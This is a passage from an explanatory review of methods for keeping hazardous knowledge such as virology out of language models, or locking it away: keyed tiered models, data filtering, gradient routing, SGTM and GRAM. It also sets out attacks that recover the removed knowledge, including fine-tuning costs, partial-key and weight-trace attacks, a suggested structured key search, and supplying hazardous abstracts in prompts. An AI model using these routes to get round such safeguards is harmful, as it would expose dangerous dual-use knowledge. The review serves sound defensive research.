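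$$\mathcal{L}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{private}}\big[-\log p_{\text{key}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{public}}\big[D\big(p_{\text{pub}}^{\text{before}} \,\|\, p_{\text{pub}}\big)\big]$$

Here $p_{\text{pub}}^{\text{before}}$ gives the public arrangement's predictions before this stage, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

Running both arrangements at every step roughly doubles the compute needed for pretraining, but running the keyed one only every twentieth step adds about 5% and works almost as well. The public version of the smaller model also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss.

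### What the key unlocked

El Feghali and colleagues could not test dangerous knowledge on models this small, so they used three substitutes. For the first, they fine-tuned the 650-million-parameter model on four billion tokens of Spanish. The keyed arrangement steadily improved at predicting Spanish text, while its English stayed stable. The public arrangement did not improve at Spanish, and its English did not get worse.

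Next, they taught the same model to follow instructions. A larger language model judged the replies, and within 500 steps the keyed arrangement's win rate rose from about 50% to above 85%, while the public arrangement's fell to about 15%. These figures add up to about 100%, which suggests that the judge compared the two arrangements with each other. If so, the public arrangement's lower win rate only reflects the keyed arrangement's improvement. The public arrangement's loss on the instruction data is better evidence that it learned nothing, since that loss stayed essentially flat.

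The third experiment used the 180-million-parameter model and 400 invented people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. No two people shared a profession, hobby or salary, and the salaries were not round numbers, so guessing would rarely work. The training texts stated each person's details in all 24 possible orders. After about 25 passes through the data, the keyed arrangement recalled everything, while the public arrangement never scored above zero.

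The method can also provide several levels of access. A 180-million-parameter model with three keys learned German at the first level, Turkish at the second and Spanish at the third. Each higher level also kept the languages from the levels below, and the model's loss on public text hardly changed. A hospital could use such levels for staff with different clearances. They would suit separate departments such as cardiology and oncology less well, because neither group of doctors should automatically inherit the other's access.

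### Attacks on the published weights

El Feghali and colleagues ran three attacks on the model that had memorised the biographies, all assuming full access to its weights.

In the first, a version of the held-out recovery test, the attacker had half of the biographies but no key, and fine-tuned the public arrangement on that half. The model soon memorised it, but after 100 epochs it recalled nothing from the other half, no better than an ordinary model that had never seen any of the biographies. Password-locked models were far less resistant to recovery in similar tests.

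The missing biographies were still in the weights, because the key restores all of them. The experiment therefore also shows that the held-out test can miss knowledge that is present.

In the second attack, El Feghali and colleagues gave the attacker a random part of the key. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps, then rose steeply. They compare this to a cryptographic secret, where a nearly correct key is as useless as a wrong one. Guessing the key blindly is infeasible, since even a compact encoding of the smaller model's key takes about 48,000 bits.

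The third attack looked for traces of the key in the weights. After private fine-tuning, the MLP neurons that the key moves tend to have smaller weights than the others. An attacker who knew how many neurons the key moves could pick those with the smallest weights, and about 54% of the picks would be correct. This helps identify which neurons are swapped but not which ones are swapped with each other, and the number of possible pairings is still enormous.

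These attacks are a reasonable start, but none of them is a structured search for the key. Recall may be a poor guide for such a search, because it stays at zero until the key is almost complete. The loss on ordinary English could be a better guide, because joint pretraining makes the fully keyed model good at English. An attacker could try swaps one at a time and keep those that lower the loss. They would need no private data and could use the trace in the weights to choose where to begin. Whether the loss changes smoothly enough for this to work is unknown. El Feghali and colleagues list structured searches of this kind and analysis of the model's activations among the attacks they did not try.

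They also attacked only the memorised facts. Someone who wanted the hidden Spanish could fine-tune the public model on Spanish text, which is easy to find. The model would learn some Spanish regardless of the lock, so a useful test would compare how fast it learns with how fast a model with no hidden Spanish learns. The same test would matter for a hazardous science, where an attacker can find textbooks but not the developer's private data.

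Tiered Language Models have no cryptographic proof of security. The evidence for them is three experiments on models far smaller than those in commercial use, whereas a standard encryption method rests on a precise mathematical assumption and has withstood decades of attacks. The design is meant to stay secure after the weights are released, and it passed these tests, but they are not enough to justify publishing hazardous knowledge behind such a key. A developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a leaked key or a better attack would expose the knowledge permanently.

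A developer could avoid that risk by publishing an ordinary base model and giving a private adapter only to authorised users. The public files would not contain the private knowledge. El Feghali and colleagues object that adapters are harder to distribute and serve, and that withholding weights prevents outsiders from studying them. Their key takes about 6 kilobytes for the 180-million-parameter model, while an adapter that performs similarly takes about 3 megabytes. For a 100-billion-parameter model, they estimate 266 kilobytes for the key and 1.9 gigabytes for the adapter. Even 1.9 gigabytes is a manageable download, so the extra security seems worth the inconvenience for dangerous material.

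Both approaches protect only what the developer adds after general pretraining. If the public training text already covers virology, the public model will be able to answer questions about it without a key. The developer first has to keep that material out of the weights that everyone uses. GRAM addresses this problem during pretraining.

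## Separating the domain during pretraining

Unlearning aims to reproduce a model that never learned the domain, so that model is the standard for judging any later removal. It is also a practical standard because an attacker with such a model has no domain knowledge to recover and must find the material and train the model on it, as they would after perfect removal.

### Filtering the training data

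Developers approximate a model that was never taught a domain by deleting documents about it before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2026, first released in August 2025). They used a language model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data. The strong filter removed all the others, 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the last phase of training, a weaker version also kept documents that a small classifier labelled harmless.

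The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP biology. The filtered models scored at chance on a fill-in version of the test, with no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise their biology scores, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on the biology papers themselves for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times as long as defences added after pretraining lasted.

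Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing:

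$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

After correction for guessing, the model's accuracy was about 12% without the filter and 8% with it. Filtering did not significantly reduce performance on general knowledge, code or prose. The model had little hazardous knowledge even without the filter, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a stronger model.

Chen and colleagues also filtered less aggressively, choosing a threshold that left harmless abilities intact, and this may explain part of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. Their filter caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it removed was hazardous, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025).

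They also found it hard to tell a good filter from a bad one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, was their best classifier on test documents written by language models. When they added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the filter stopped working and the hazard score rose slightly.

Companies already use such filters on models they release. OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), describes filtering hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data.

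### The price of teaching the domain back

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a training run of ten thousand steps takes about ten hours on a high-end graphics processor and costs about 50 dollars. An attacker may need fewer steps at a higher learning rate. O'Brien and colleagues used only one rate, $2 \times 10^{-5}$. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, a model pretrained on filtered data held out at one learning rate but broke when the rate was tripled.

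O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is affordable but argue that data is the main obstacle. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This argument is plausible for expert knowledge scattered over thousands of papers, but it is much less reassuring where the excluded data is already in a public database.

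In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues studied such a case in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. They trained ESM-2-type models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 when the training data included viral proteins, but by only 0.071 when it did not. For other proteins, the correlation rose by 0.23 either way.

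The damage was uneven across virus families. Retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the largest filtered model's lost performance at predicting hidden amino acids, while its predictions for mutations in the influenza family hardly got worse.

Fine-tuning on the excluded sequences restored the lost performance at every model size. The cost rose with size, reaching 47 to 79 dollars of computing for the largest model. The model with 650 million parameters needed only about a quarter as much computation. Even for the largest model, fine-tuning took well under 1% of the computation used in pretraining.

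A filtered model may also contain more information about the excluded subject than its training data suggests. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that simple linear probes could extract dual-use information from the internal representations of such models. A model can evidently learn part of the excluded subject from related data that passes the filter.

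### Routing a domain into removable weights

Filtering produces a single model with a fixed set of knowledge. A developer who wants to offer virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory has to train a second model, and the filtered model still learns from any virology documents that the filter misses. Gradient routing attempts to solve both problems.

Ordinary training lets every text change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, use labels on the training data to control which parts of the network each text can change. In its simplest form, the update to a weight $\theta_j$ becomes

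$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(x)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $m_j(x)$ is a mask that depends on the text $x$. If virology texts have a mask of 1 for a small group of weights and 0 for the rest, they can change only that group. The developer can delete the group after training.

Cloud and colleagues argue that routing has an advantage over filtering with the same labels because it also affects unlabelled text, an effect they call absorption. In one experiment, they forced everything the model learned from predicting the word "California" into a single coordinate of its hidden state. That coordinate also came to represent "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They attribute this to labelled examples first building useful features in the chosen region. Those features then help predict related,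 unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

Gradient routing was tested on a small model trained on children's stories, with the aim of removing the model's ability to predict stories that mentioned trees or forests. When every such story was labelled, filtering them out of the training data was the most robust to retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of that ability than filtering did, but it made the model worse at predicting the other stories.

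They also routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a region of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the region harmed the model's performance on general text at least as much as on biology text, so the model needed a short repair. After the repair and retraining on two biology documents, loss was 0.182 higher than before the deletion on biology text and 0.032 higher on general text. The larger increase on biology text shows that biology knowledge had become concentrated in the region.

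### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues separated the domain more cleanly with selective gradient masking (SGTM), which reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for it. Training on labelled domain text runs the whole model but updates only the reserved weights. Training on text known to be harmless switches off the reserved weights, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. When it is unclear whether text belongs to the domain, all the weights train as usual. Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients as they flowed back through the network, which also distorted the updates to other weights. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally and then discards the unwanted ones.

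The main experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with RMU and with two filters. The weak filter dropped biology articles, and the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of an unfiltered model:

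| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Recovering the removed knowledge through fine-tuning took seven times as many steps with SGTM as with RMU, and as many as with the strict filter. SGTM also retained more knowledge of neighbouring sciences than the strict filter, but it slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5%. The resulting slight weakness in general ability probably explains some of its resistance to fine-tuning. In the later stages, SGTM recovered at the same pace as a weakly filtered model that Shilov and colleagues had stopped training early to match its general ability.

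Another experiment measured how much knowledge ends up outside the reserved weights. A model with 64 million parameters was trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the domain to remove and a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Larger models leaked less, though 64 million parameters was the largest size tested.

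### How GRAM trains its modules

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, extends the idea to several domains at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, published it in July. Each layer keeps its normal MLP block, called the core, and gains one small extra MLP for each restricted domain. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

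$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0. Labels on the data control the switches during training, so the model has no router that a prompt could fool. These are the rules for each batch, with the probabilities from the main experiment:

| Batch | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
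|---|---|---|
| Virology | Core and virology module | Virology module always, core half the time |
| General text | Core, plus one random module a fifth of the time | Every part that runs |
| Unlabelled (partial-label test only) | Core and all modules | Core and all modules |

For these purposes the core includes everything the domains share, such as the attention layers.

The core therefore learns from virology text too. In a test on children's stories, never letting the core learn from text on the separated topics gave the best isolation, but weakened performance both in general and on the topics the model was meant to keep. Always letting it learn from that text improved both, but made removal much less effective. Running a random module on some general text keeps the core stable whether modules are on or off. Running one on all general text makes the core depend on the modules, so deleting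 them damages general performance.

After training, the developer chooses which modules to enable for each user. A vetted laboratory might get the core and the virology module, while the public gets only the core. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each. For an open-weight release, the developer can delete the restricted modules before publishing. Tiered Language Models, by contrast, leave the hidden knowledge in the public files.

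### Measuring removal by compute

Roland and colleagues measure success by cross-entropy, the average loss when predicting the next token. Raw losses are hard to compare because each further improvement takes more training than the last. They therefore convert each loss into training time. Let $L_i(s)$ be the loss on domain $i$ that an ordinary model, trained on everything, reaches after $s$ steps. If a model's final loss is $\ell$ and the ordinary model's is $\ell_{\text{base}}$, the compute ratio is

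$$\text{CR} = \frac{L_i^{-1}(\ell)}{L_i^{-1}(\ell_{\text{base}})}$$

If the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and matches a GRAM model's virology loss at step 6,000, the GRAM model's compute ratio for virology is 0.6. The ratio should be high on general text and permitted domains and low on restricted domains.

A ratio of 0.6 does not mean that the model kept 60% of its virology. Much of the skill needed to predict a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, which the core should keep. The right comparison is with a filtered model, whose ratio is also well above zero. Here are the results for a small model on children's stories, where the "domains" were four story topics:

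| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

MaxEnt is an unlearning method for models that have already been trained. It trains the model to spread its next-token probabilities as evenly as possible on forget-set text, and trains it normally on the retain set to preserve performance there. Here it removed less of the target knowledge than the other methods, and a little fine-tuning restored nearly all of what it had removed.

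The LoRA version trains a base model on general data only, then adds one adapter per domain. It was the worst version at general stories, so its low scores on removed topics, which look like the best result, are partly due to the model being weaker.

### The test on real dual-use text

For the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's specialised code. The general data included ordinary arXiv papers in the same format as the restricted ones, so that a model could not improve on a restricted domain just by learning that format.

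GRAM and LoRA both gave results close to those of filtering on general text, permitted domains and removed domains, and were about as resistant to fine-tuning. Each method used the compute of a single training run, whereas filtering needed a separate run for each of the five combinations of domains. Fine-tuning again reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

GRAM combined domains better than LoRA did. Its virology score stayed the same when all four modules were on, although training had never run more than one at a time. Adding the four adapters together made LoRA worse in every category. But if each user needs only one domain and the labels are good, adapters on a filtered base model seem just as effective and are simpler to build. The test may overstate how well adapters work, since Roland and colleagues note that small domains and a single pass through the data suit LoRA.

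The strongest evidence for GRAM comes from 400-million-parameter models, in a version of the test that hid half of the labels. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general, so both learned from the unlabelled virology. Their compute ratio on the restricted domains was 0.85, while GRAM's was 0.60. GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption but did not test this explanation directly.

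The experiment hid labels at random, so the labelled half was a representative sample of each domain. A real classifier, however, tends to miss particular kinds of document, perhaps a farming paper that includes a hazardous method, and the modules might not learn to absorb those. Roland and colleagues list such label errors as an open question.

### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, training the larger models on more data. GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size. Its score on permitted virology jumped at the largest size, which they attribute to a change in how they combined training batches. As models grew, removal left them further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the restricted domains. Small models mostly learn general language, which helps in every domain, while larger ones also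 learn specialist knowledge that general text can't supply.

This trend is encouraging for the method but is weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are, because the compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size. The larger models were still better at the removed domains than the smaller ones, and what an attacker can do depends on a model's absolute ability.

Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with model size, at least partly because of how the test was designed. The attacker always had 512 passages per domain, or about half a million tokens, while larger models were pretrained on more domain text. The attacker's text was equal to about 22% of the pretraining text on each domain for the 50-million-parameter model and about 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter model.

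Half a million tokens is also very little for a determined attacker. Recovering Wikipedia biology from SGTM took 92 million. Roland and colleagues say their test models a limited attacker, and they expect a larger attack to recover part of the knowledge even from filtered models. These results suggest that GRAM, like filtering, forces an attacker to teach the model the domain. The protein models show that this can take little training when the data is available.

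No one has shown how well GRAM models perform practical tasks, either. Cross-entropy usually predicts this, but Roland and colleagues did not ask their models any virology questions. They also stopped before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training updates the whole model, and could move restricted knowledge into the core or make the core rely on modules that some users lack. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not applied GRAM to any production model and is not sure it ever will.

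### Knowledge from outside the weights

A model that never learned virology can still use information about it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of hazardous biology papers. Their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, which a search tool could easily supply. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness, and nothing in GRAM's design would prevent it.

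Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, every defence failed.

A company that hosts its model can screen prompts for such material, but the developer of an open-weight model can't. O'Brien has since argued that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and that developers need ways to stop a model from both learning restricted material and reasoning about it when it appears in a prompt. O'Brien thinks this will require new science because scaling up known techniques will not achieve it.
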